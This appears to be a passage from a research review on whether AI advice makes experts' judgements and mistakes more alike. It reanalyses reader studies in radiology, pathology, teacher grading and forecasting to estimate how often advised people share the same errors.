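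AI assistance can make judgements more alike even when it has such uneven effects, helping some people and harming others. Suppose the right probability is 70%, and one radiologist says 30% while another says 75%. If both then adopt the AI's estimate of 50%, the first radiologist's error falls by 20 percentage points and the second's rises by 15, but their estimates are now identical.

The one thing that did predict the effect was how good the AI's advice was. The supplement groups the readings by the size of the AI's own error:

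| Distance between the AI and the reference standard | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 points | 81.9% | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20–40 points | 11.1% | 1.5 points larger |
| 40–60 points | 5.0% | 3.6 points larger |
| 60–80 points | 1.9% | 6.6 points larger |
| 80–100 points | 0.2% | 16.8 points larger |

Of these imaging studies, this one comes closest to reporting what happens when the AI is wrong, but it doesn't measure shared error. Radiologists did worse when the AI was wrong, and their performance fell further when its error was larger. The average rise of 17 points could mean that nearly everyone moved somewhat towards the AI's answer, or that a few people adopted it completely while the rest ignored it. The first would produce many more shared mistakes. A reanalysis could distinguish the two by examining the spread of radiologists' answers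 on the X-rays the AI got wrong.

The direction of the AI's error also mattered. When the AI's probability was 40 to 60 points too high, the radiologists' error grew by about 5 points. When it was too low by the same amount, their error shrank by about 2. So they were more easily persuaded that a finding was present than that it was absent. Consistent with this, Patel's analysis of the larger dataset, *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, found that radiologists who had AI, with or without the patient's history, were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up than those who had the history alone.

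In chest X-rays, false alarms may therefore be the mistakes that readers are most likely to share. In the Swedish mammography study, by contrast, the AI led readers to recall fewer women and to drop flags on cancers. The studies differed in case mix, AI threshold and the form of the advice, so they don't seem to support a general rule about whether shared mistakes will be false alarms or missed findings.

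In a follow-up article in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Udongwo and Dako drew attention to how unpredictable the effect was. Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'* reports that they wondered whether an AI and a radiologist together might be too many cooks. They agreed with Yu and colleagues that hospitals may need to tailor AI assistance to individual doctors. The article appears to be a commentary on the original results, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

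### Do juniors move towards seniors?

A popular explanation for rising agreement is that AI helps weaker readers perform as well as stronger ones. That would be a fairly benign kind of convergence, and some evidence fits it. In the hip-fracture study, nine of the ten pairs of readers include at least one of the three less experienced doctors, and the two senior radiologists' totals hardly changed, so most of the rise in kappa must have come from the juniors. The juniors' average AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.818, roughly halving the gap between them and the seniors.

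Twilt and colleagues found a similar result in their prostate study, which had far more readers. AI assistance raised AUROC by 0.053 for the 27 non-experts and by 0.018 for the 34 experts. Non-experts with AI had a higher AUROC than experts without it, though large differences between individual non-experts remained.

The pattern is weaker in other studies. In the ultrasound study, the juniors gained 18 percentage points, but the seniors also gained 12. In the capsule study, the less experienced readers agreed less with one another. In the chest X-ray contest, scores rose by 20 points for junior doctors, 25 for mid-level doctors and 17 for seniors. By 2021, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* had found that results differed on whether novices or experienced readers gain more.

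An older study of lung nodules does not fit the junior-to-senior explanation well. Wataya, Yanagawa and colleagues (2022), in *Radiologists with and without deep learning–based computer-aided diagnosis*, divided 15 radiologists into three groups of five by experience, and each radiologist assessed 101 nodules or masses. Of the three groups, only the two less experienced ones became significantly more accurate, but agreement rose in all three for nearly every feature. The most experienced radiologists had no seniors to catch up with, so they may have become less erratic or relied on the same AI output. With only five people in that group, the study may also have missed a small gain in accuracy. Fujifilm, which supplied the software, paid for the research.

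Researchers can also accidentally make juniors appear to catch up if they use the same unaided session both to classify a radiologist as weak and to measure her improvement with AI. If she had a bad day, she will probably do better next time with or without AI. In Yu and colleagues' supplement, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of benefit from AI when the researchers used the same readings for both purposes. When they split the readings, so that different ones measured weakness and benefit, the figure fell to 0.08 and was compatible with zero.

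Sorting doctors by years of experience, as the hip and ultrasound studies did, avoids this problem. But the groups were very small, with only two senior doctors in each study. I put the most weight on the prostate study here, though its comparison of experts and non-experts was exploratory.

Even where juniors improve most, they may be moving towards the AI rather than the seniors. In the hip-fracture study, juniors using AI found an average of 80.8% of the fractures, while the seniors found 84.6% and 88.5%. The AI on its own also found 80.8%. That could be a coincidence, and the juniors did not necessarily find the same fractures as the AI. When the AI and the seniors are both better than the juniors, moving towards either would raise the juniors' totals in much the same way.

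Only cases that the seniors get right without help and the AI gets wrong can show whether juniors are reading more carefully or following the AI. If juniors keep or find the correct answer in those cases, the AI has perhaps taught them to look more carefully. If they switch to the AI's answer, they have become more like the software, and a senior colleague who also uses it may be swayed in the same way.

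### Four products on the same patients

The Munich study could help answer this because its readers used several AI products. As EMJ reports, Lemke and colleagues had five radiologists with one to six years of experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read the cases once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. The reference standard was the final clinical report, with CT findings where available.

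None of the four products consistently improved accuracy. Several combinations of radiologist and product did worse on fluid around the lungs and on lung nodules because of extra false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying because a confident reader has less reason to ask a colleague. In some combinations, the radiologists did ask for senior help less often.

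EMJ does not mention agreement between the radiologists or results for cases on which a product was wrong, but the study's design would allow both to be analysed. For each patient, 40 pairs of readings come from two different radiologists using the same product, and 120 come from two different radiologists using different products. Both sets contain the same patients, radiologists and products, which is necessary for comparing radiologists who share an AI with those who use separate ones.

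The most informative patients would be those for whom one product (A) was wrong and another (B) was right. The earlier model, in which readers are right 80% of the time alone and adopt the AI's answer half the time, gives a rough idea of the effect sharing could have.

| Advice the two radiologists received | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Both used A | 36% |
| One used A, the other B | 6% |
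| Both used B | 1% |
| Neither used AI | 4% |

Real differences would probably be smaller than those in the model. If the four products nearly always failed on the same X-rays, few patients would be in this group.

The sample looks large enough for a reanalysis. If a product was wrong about a given finding in 5% of patients, there would be 60 cases in which the AI was wrong, compared with ten in the whole hip-fracture study. Anyone reanalysing the data would have to account for the radiologists having seen each patient up to five times, with only two weeks between sessions. They would also need to check whether the order of the products varied, because EMJ reports only that the order of the cases was random. If all five radiologists used the same product in the same session, any two readings of a patient made with the same product would also come after the same amount of practice and the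 same number of earlier looks at that patient. This could make the readings more alike for reasons unrelated to the AI.

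## Judgements recorded before and after advice, and experiments with wrong advice

In sequential studies, an expert records an answer, sees the AI's, and can then immediately revise her own. Researchers can therefore count how many experts switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how many switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Because an ordinary set of cases contains few AI errors, some researchers also deliberately give experts wrong advice.

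### Pathologists who could revise their answers

Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*, tested an AI that interprets immunohistochemistry, which stains tissue to make one protein visible under the microscope. Eight pathologists, four of them residents, each judged 200 images. They recorded where in the cell the stain was, how strong it was and what share of cells it covered, choosing from four options for each. Then they saw the AI's answers and could keep or change their own.

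Half of the images came from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection whose labels served as the reference standard. On these images, the eight pathologists gave 800 answers to each question. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published percentages.

| | Location | Intensity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' accuracy before seeing the AI | 68% | 57% | 52% |
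| Pathologists' accuracy afterwards | 70% | 60% | 56% |
| AI's accuracy | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| First answers that differed from the AI's | 216 | 275 | 329 |
| – changed to the AI's answer | 74 | 77 | 70 |
| – kept | 137 | 196 | 231 |
| – changed to a third answer | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| Net gain in correct answers | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Net gain if they had followed the AI equally often, but at random | 30 | 29 | 27 |

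For location and intensity, 151 of the 158 changes were to the AI's answer. A second look at the image alone would probably have produced more varied changes, so the AI was almost certainly the main cause.

Many of these changes were towards a wrong answer. Pathologists switched to the AI's answer on location 74 times but gained only about 16 correct answers overall. If every switch either corrected an error or introduced one, 45 went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. Any switches from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of wrong answers adopted, so at least 29 of the 74 were wrong. By the same reasoning, at least 27 of the 77 on intensity were wrong. Rounding and the few third answers could lower these minimums to about 23 and 22. The AI was wrong about location on only 21 images, so two or more pathologists must have switched to the same wrong answer on at least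 one of them.

The pathologists also showed little sign of knowing when to follow the AI. If they had accepted its answer on location all 216 times, their accuracy would have risen to 79%, a gain of 88 correct answers. Accepting a random third of those answers would have gained about 30, but they gained about 16. On intensity and quantity they did roughly as well as random acceptance. Rounding could move each actual gain by up to eight answers, and the third answers make the result for quantity less certain, but the pathologists showed no clear skill at picking out the good advice on any of the three questions.

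Average agreement between the pathologists rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Leiby and colleagues call this figure Cohen's kappa, but their methods section describes the share of pairs who gave the same answer. If the figure is that share, agreement rose by 6 percentage points for location, 8 for intensity and 6 for quantity. Had the pathologists' errors been independent, their higher accuracy would have raised agreement by at most about 3, 4 and 4 points respectively. The remainder is homogenisation in the sense used here. If the figures are kappas, the same conclusion holds for location and intensity unless chance agreement was above about 50%.

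The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these calculations. The AI was trained on the atlas's labels, so some of its lead over the pathologists may come from having learned the atlas's labelling conventions. Leiby and colleagues doubt that the labels are a gold standard, and some of the pathologists' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

The other 100 images came from a Stanford database. The pathologists adopted the AI's answer in 18% to 21% of disagreements on these images, compared with 21% to 34% on the atlas images, and agreement rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. The Stanford images had no reference labels, so we can't tell whether the pathologists converged on correct answers.

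### Holding on to a first answer

Leiby and colleagues' figures show that the AI alone did better on all three questions than pathologists and AI together, although they claim that the combination did better than either alone. They suggest that the pathologists did worse than the AI partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already given.

The three-reader model gives a rough estimate of how much anchoring could make a sequential study understate shared errors. If recording a first answer cut adoption of the AI's answer from 50% to 28%, the rate for intensity in the pathology study, two readers would both be wrong on 18% rather than 36% of the cases the AI gets wrong. A sequential study would find about half of the shared errors that the same AI causes when its output is on screen throughout.

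Anchoring on their first answers is only one possible reason why the pathologists kept most of them. They may have distrusted an unfamiliar system, or looked again and still thought they were right. Researchers could test for anchoring by asking for a first answer on a randomly chosen half of the cases and showing the AI's answer immediately on the rest. Anchoring would also make pathologists less likely to correct their mistakes, so a sequential study may understate the AI's benefit as well as its harm.

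An older study of prostate biopsies avoided this problem because its pathologists could not see their earlier answers. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) asked 14 pathologists, three of them in training, to grade 100 biopsies unaided on a six-point scale from benign to the most aggressive cancer. At least three months later, the pathologists graded the same biopsies again with the AI's grade and a coloured map of the tumour on screen. The reference standard was the consensus of three specialists.

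| Quadratic weighted kappa | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pathologist and the reference standard | 0.799 | 0.872 |
| Typical pair of pathologists | 0.737 | 0.859 |
| Spread of the pathologists' kappas with the reference (interquartile range) | 0.113 | 0.073 |

The AI's kappa with the reference was 0.854. Nine of the ten pathologists who had scored below that unaided improved with the AI's help. The scores of the four who had started above it fell only slightly.

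The pathologists agreed much more with each other when they used AI, but their higher accuracy could explain the increase. If their errors had been unrelated, the kappa between two pathologists would be roughly the product of their kappas with the reference standard, which is 0.64 without AI and 0.76 with it. The actual kappas were about 0.10 higher in both cases, so the pathologists agreed more than independent graders would, but AI did not increase this excess. This is a rough calculation from medians, and the three specialists who set the reference standard may share habits with the pathologists. Even so, the result contrasts with the staining study, where agreement rose by more than accuracy could explain.

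Because the order was fixed, practice may have contributed to the results. Bulten and colleagues added 60 biopsies that none of the pathologists had seen, and the pathologists did even better on those, with a kappa of 0.910, so remembering old cases can't be the main reason for the good results. The new biopsies may have been easier, since the AI also scored higher on them.

### When the advice is wrong

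In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but were controlled by the researchers. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The AI did not exist as a working product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

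When the advice was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch says the team had expected some effect on novices but was surprised to find one even in very experienced readers.

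These results imply a lot of shared error, although Dratsch and colleagues measured each radiologist's accuracy, not how often two were wrong together. If two readers are each wrong on 80% of cases, both must be wrong on at least 60%, because each is right on only 20%. If their errors are unrelated within this set of cases, both are wrong on 64%. For very experienced readers, who were wrong on about 55%, the minimum is 9% and the figure for unrelated errors is 30%.

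The experiment can't show how much of this the advice caused. It compared mammograms with right advice to mammograms with wrong advice, and the radiologists might have found some of the 12 difficult without any advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

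The ten correct suggestions at the start probably mattered too. In a Seoul experiment reported by Imaging Technology News (2023), 30 readers judged 120 chest X-rays alone and then again with one of two AIs, without knowing that there were two. Readers with the more accurate AI changed their answers more often. This is encouraging, but it also means that readers may accept most of the few mistakes a very good AI makes. In the three-reader model, two readers who adopted the AI's answer 80% of the time would share 71% of its mistakes.

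### Real AI errors, before and after

A mammography experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026 used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged the images alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. The 60 mammograms in the analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

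The typical reader's miss rate on these cancers thus rose from 29% to 61%. If two such readers miss cancers independently, the share they both miss rises from about 8% to 37%. Even if their misses are not independent, two readers who each miss 61% must both miss at least 22% of the cancers, whereas two who each miss 29% may have no misses in common. These shares are inferred, because joint misses were apparently not counted, and they are imprecise because there were only 14 cancers.

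Eye-tracking results may partly explain the fall. When the AI had left a cancer unmarked, readers made slightly fewer fixations than they had unaided (0.44 per second instead of 0.47), and the fixations were slightly shorter. These differences are probably too small to account for such a large fall by themselves.

Readers did better with the AI even on healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked. The typical reader's specificity, the share of these women correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that the marks came with scores. The AI marked anything it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and in one published example a healthy woman's image had three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of ten readers flagged something on that image unaided, but only two did with the AI. An expert could reasonably take a mark with a score of 10 as reassurance, so whether such advice counts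 as wrong depends on whether it is judged by the mark or the score.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower both sensitivity and false alarms even if no reader followed a particular mark. The design doesn't exclude this, because the AI session always came second. AuntMinnie does not give results for the 26 mammograms on which the AI had correctly suggested a cancer. Those results would help test this explanation, because a general reluctance to recall should reduce recalls there too.

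In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans. To balance the order of reading with and without AI, the radiologists read half of the scans with a commercial AI and half without it, then swapped after at least four weeks. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. When using the AI, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images, so they could not form their own judgement first.

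The table shows what they recommended for the ten false alarms. Each group had three readers, which gives 30 recommendations per condition.

| Readers | Follow-up scans recommended without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 10 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 11 | 9 |

Kim and colleagues do not report shared errors, but these counts prove that shared errors increased among the inexperienced readers. Without the AI, the three readers made ten unnecessary recommendations, so two or more of them can have been wrong on at most five of the ten false alarms. With the AI they made 22, so two or more must have been wrong on at least six. A majority vote of the three would therefore have sent more patients for unnecessary scans with the AI than without it. The proof covers only three readers and ten findings, and it depends on two senior neuroradiologists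 having correctly judged the findings harmless.

The same three readers also benefited most, as their sensitivity for real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%. Across all nine readers, specificity was 79% both with and without AI, so the overall figure did not show that the novices had come to share the AI's false alarms while the others had improved slightly.

Readers can also make the same decision without being convinced by the AI. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. Training radiologists to judge the AI's output more critically could not correct that sort of convergence.

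Other recent studies record clinicians' reasons for changing their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents who changed a mammogram's category said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they'd overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. This is weak evidence, because people don't always know why they changed their minds, but it suggests that the same AI can prompt clinicians both to look again and to simply defer to it.

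Explanations may not do much to reduce deference to wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a language model's misleading answer often kept their previous diagnosis or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is extremely uncertain, with one confidence interval running from 6 to more than 5,000.

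Experiments with wrong advice would be more useful here if researchers scored them case by case. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts a resident as showing automation bias when her answer matches the AI's incorrect suggestion, not whenever she is wrong. Two residents who meet that definition on the same case have therefore made the same mistake. To measure how far the advice spread that error, researchers would only need to count the matches for each case and compare them with those from an unaided reading.

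### The same wrong score from a colleague or an AI

Experts may follow any adviser, so it matters whether they follow an AI more than a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work with a score of 5 out of 10 and then scored it herself. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

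The score was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers out of five, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the fair score was easy to work out.

| Average distance from the fair score | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
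| Score too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label made a difference only when the score was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues estimated that difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. For the lenient score, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

Most of the gap from the fair score therefore appeared under both labels. Some of it may have come from the wrong score and some from the teachers' own habits. The experiment can't separate these, because no group graded the same work without seeing a score. The results do suggest that a wrong score from a colleague can be almost as hard to correct as one from an AI. But one AI can give the same wrong score to every teacher in a country, whereas colleagues will usually make different mistakes.

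Goulas and colleagues measured how far teachers' scores were from the fair score, not whether teachers shared an error. An average distance of 1.6 points could mean that about half of the teachers left the 5 unchanged while the rest corrected it fully, or that everyone moved about halfway to 8. In the first case, some pairs of teachers would include one who caught the mistake, whereas in the second, every teacher would still mark the student down and averaging several teachers' scores would not help. We would need the distribution of scores to tell which pattern is closer to what happened.

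The paper's explanation for the harsh case is less convincing than the result. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent, yet they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so a teacher who had just accepted a score might have rated its source more highly to justify accepting it.

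## Experiments that count shared mistakes

Most of the experiments described so far report how accurate each person was, but not how often two people made the same mistake. He, Li and colleagues (2025) counted these shared mistakes in *Tool and tutor?* (also titled *Tool and Trainer?*). The paper covers two randomised experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, in which 576 medical students with no experience of radiology learned to judge whether a nodule on a lung CT scan was cancerous.

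Every student attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then took a test of 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. Pathology after surgery confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up without significant change confirmed the benign nodules. The AI's full output was an outline of the nodule, seven features such as its volume and location, and a probability of cancer. If a probability of 50% or more counts as a verdict of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

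In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 336 students to four groups of 84. One group saw the AI's output during the test, a second during the workshop, a third during both, and the fourth never saw it.

### Two measures of shared error

To calculate their common-error index, He and colleagues took each scan a student got wrong and counted how many others in her group also got it wrong. They averaged these counts over all her mistakes to get her score, then averaged the scores across students. If a student was wrong on two scans, and 20 others were wrong on one and 40 on the other, her score is 30. The maximum is 83, the number of other students in the group.

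The dependence penalty measures what shared mistakes cost a panel. The researchers formed panels of three from students in the same group, who never met, and took the majority verdict on each scan. They then compared the panel's accuracy with what Condorcet's reasoning predicts for three members with error rates q₁, q₂ and q₃ whose mistakes are independent:

penalty = [1 − (q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃)] − actual panel accuracy

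| | No AI | AI in the test | AI in the workshop | AI in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 67.8% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 81.3% |
| Common-error index | 47.1 | 25.7 | 41.3 | 21.2 |
| Panel accuracy if mistakes were independent | 75.6% | 84.9% | 79.7% | 90.8% |
| Actual panel accuracy | 70.5% | 82.6% | 73.3% | 88.8% |
| Dependence penalty | 5.1 points | 2.3 points | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |

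Students who shared an AI during the test became more accurate and their mistakes became less alike, which is not what one would expect from the three-reader model. Majority voting added 2.7 percentage points to accuracy for unaided students and 7.1 points for students who had the AI in the test. Panels of students who had the AI in both phases did better than the AI alone, so they can't simply have been following it.

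AI in the workshop alone had a different effect. It made individual students about 3 points more accurate, but the penalty went up slightly.

### Did the mistakes really become less alike?

The index falls automatically when mistakes become rarer, because fewer people can share each one. Unaided students were wrong on 32.2% of scans, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, each would have been shared by about 27 of the 83 other students. The actual figure of 47.1 is 1.8 times that. The same calculation gives 1.3 for AI in the test, 1.7 for AI in the workshop and 1.4 for both. The fall therefore remains for the two groups that had AI in the test, but the group with AI only in the test now has the lowest ratio. The group with AI in both phases has the lowest unadjusted index mainly because it made the fewest mistakes.

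The penalty also depends on accuracy. If the AI had removed mistakes from the unaided group's results evenly, with each mistake equally likely to disappear whichever scan it was on, the penalty would have been roughly 5.5 points for the group with AI in the test and 4.3 for the group with AI in both the workshop and the test. The actual penalties were much lower, at 2.3 and 2.0. For the group with AI in the workshop only, the penalty would have been about 5.7, so higher accuracy alone could explain around half of that group's small rise.

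The AI seems to have helped most on the scans that misled nearly everyone. Without AI, individual students mistook about 43% of the benign nodules for cancer and their panels mistook 41.5%, so second and third opinions barely reduced the false alarms. With AI, the panels' rate fell to 13.2%. Advice from the same AI can apparently correct a mistake that many readers make, provided the AI doesn't make it too.

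When students had AI only in the test, the overall penalty was lower, but the panels missed 21.6% of cancers, compared with 17.5% without AI. They missed 23.0% when students had AI only in the workshop and 9.1% when students had it in both.

He and colleagues suggest that the workshop taught students a uniform way of approaching scans, whereas during the test each student could compare the AI's output with her own judgement. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that students who had only the workshop got no help with the particular scans they misread, so they kept making the same mistakes as one another.

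The difference between the penalties of 5.1 and 6.4 could also be due to chance. The paper reports that all the differences in penalty are statistically significant, but the tests compare 5,000 simulated rounds of panel-forming in each group. Running more rounds makes the p-values smaller without adding any students or scans. A better test would resample both the students and the scans, and with only 30 scans the uncertainty would probably be large.

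### When the AI was wrong

Students who had the AI in the test rejected its wrong answers about two times in three, whether or not they had also seen its output in the workshop. There were only two possible answers, so these students were wrong on about a third of the scans the AI got wrong. If two such students' mistakes on those scans were unrelated, both would be wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 36% in the three-reader model.

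But the students' error rate of one third comes from only five scans. It could mean that a third of the students were wrong on each scan, or that nearly everyone was wrong on one or two scans and nobody on the rest. A majority vote would correct most of the mistakes in the first case and almost none in the second. The unaided students' results on the same five scans also matter. He and colleagues have posted their data, so another researcher could work out both.

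These students resisted bad advice far better than the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who read only 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Perhaps it helped that the students saw a probability rather than a flat verdict, since an estimated 55% chance of cancer is easy to overrule. The students could also win money for accuracy, and the mammography task had more than two categories.

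*Beyond AI advice* provides a wider comparison, with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos. People whose own first answer was right kept it in 80% of cases when the AI wrongly disagreed. This figure isn't quite comparable with the lung study's two in three, which also covers students who would have been wrong unaided. The same caution also led people to miss corrections, as they took the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right.

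The same paper tests a procedure that hides the AI's answer from everyone. One person and the AI judge separately, and a second unaided person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 points overall. The comparison is not equal, though, because the procedure sometimes uses two people, while the advised person works alone.

However, the procedure did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI in 53% of cases without having seen its answer. Some mistakes are easy for both people and AI to make. A study that counted every match with the AI's wrong answers as over-reliance would blame the AI for many mistakes that people make without its help.

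### What 15 scans with AI leave behind

In their second experiment, He and colleagues tested whether the AI's influence outlasts its use. They divided 240 other students into three groups of 80. One group had the AI for only the first 15 scans of the test. Another saw a version in the workshop that showed only the outline and the probability. The third group never had AI. The table covers the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without AI.

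| | Never had AI | AI on the first 15 scans | Reduced AI in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 77.8% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| Common-error index (maximum 79) | 31.9 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Index divided by the count expected by chance | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Actual panel accuracy | 82.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% |
| Dependence penalty | 5.2 points | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |

He and colleagues take the lower index and penalty after 15 assisted scans as a sign that the students kept more varied ways of judging, but this group's advantage looks like ordinary learning. Relative to chance, the index did not fall. If the students had simply made fewer mistakes, with the reduction spread evenly over the scans, their panels would have been right about 93.3% of the time, and the actual figure was 93.2%.

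Homogenisation is more plausible in the reduced workshop version. If mistakes had fallen evenly, the penalty would have dropped to about 4.3 points, but it was 5.8. Students trained on the AI's probabilities may have learned the same rules and so missed the same exceptions. With 15 scans, though, one or two unusual ones could produce a gap of that size.

Carry-over can hide much of the AI's effect in a crossover study. Fifteen assisted scans raised later unaided accuracy by 9.9 points, more than the 7.7 points gained from having the AI on screen in the first experiment. In the crossover model, carry-over of k lowers the estimated effect from a to a − k/2, so with these figures, a true effect of 7.7 points would be estimated at less than 3. Researchers could easily conclude that the AI hardly mattered when it had improved both the assisted and the unaided readings.

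Carry-over this large is unlikely in most reader studies. The participants here were beginners with a great deal to learn, and they judged the unaided scans straight after the assisted ones. Experienced radiologists would presumably learn less from 15 cases, and some of what they learned might fade during a washout of several weeks.

He and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, and with 80 or more students in each, chance differences in skill should be small. But no student judged the same scan both with and without AI, so the experiments can't show which mistakes a given student picked up from it. Every assisted student also used the same AI, so the experiments can't separate the effect of using the same AI from the effect of using any AI. Beginners may also be unusually easy to make less alike, because they had all just attended the same lecture and lacked the same knowledge.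 Radiologists with different training and experience might start with more varied mistakes, which would leave more room for AI to make them alike.

### The opposite result, and a mixed one

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) had earlier found the loss that He and colleagues did not, using experiments and a simulation. People who received AI advice gave more similar answers and became more accurate individually, but they lost much of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of advised people were far less effective than groups of unadvised people. Fügener and colleagues propose personalising the advice so that it does not push everyone the same way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a study of people checking AI behaviour, also found that people's errors overlapped more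 with the model's when they had assistance.

The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the mistakes start with the people or the AI. Advice makes shared mistakes less common when people tend to make the same error and the AI does not, and more common when the AI makes an error that people would have avoided. The lung students shared many errors that the AI did not make, and they usually rejected its wrong advice.

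In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited 991 people online to forecast six quantities, including a stock index, the number of commercial flights on a given day and Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network). Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others could consult the same model with instructions that made it overconfident and told it to ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

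The table gives the average error, scaled so that the six questions are comparable. The crowd's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd error, all questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individual error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

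On all six questions, both assistants helped individuals and neither harmed the crowd. The crowd using the biased assistant did best, but this result comes from the Bitcoin question, on which many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The biased assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth.

Without that question, the biased assistant produced a harmful pattern described in theory. Its users were individually more accurate than the control group, but their crowd's error was almost twice as large. When asked directly, this assistant overestimated all six quantities, one of them by 471%, so it would have pushed people in the same direction. The good assistant reduced both individual and crowd error.

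This evidence is limited. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, which left five questions, and they remain largely agnostic about the effect on crowds. They measured the crowd's error, not how correlated individual errors were. The control group also had some form of AI, so the experiment doesn't compare assisted forecasters with people working alone.

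*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks for the same effect outside the laboratory. It first compares three language models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This measure exaggerates the overlap because it subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. If half of the events happened, two people who picked probabilities entirely at random would have errors correlated at 0.75. The 0.77 figure therefore doesn't establish that consulting different AIs would do little to restore independence.

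The paper also examines human forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but no further than expected if people were learning more about the right answer, and the spread of forecasts did not narrow. The comparison uses the first forecasts after 1 February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied much on language models. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and the paper estimates that a proper test would need around 500 questions.

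## AI-assisted review of AI outputs for safety

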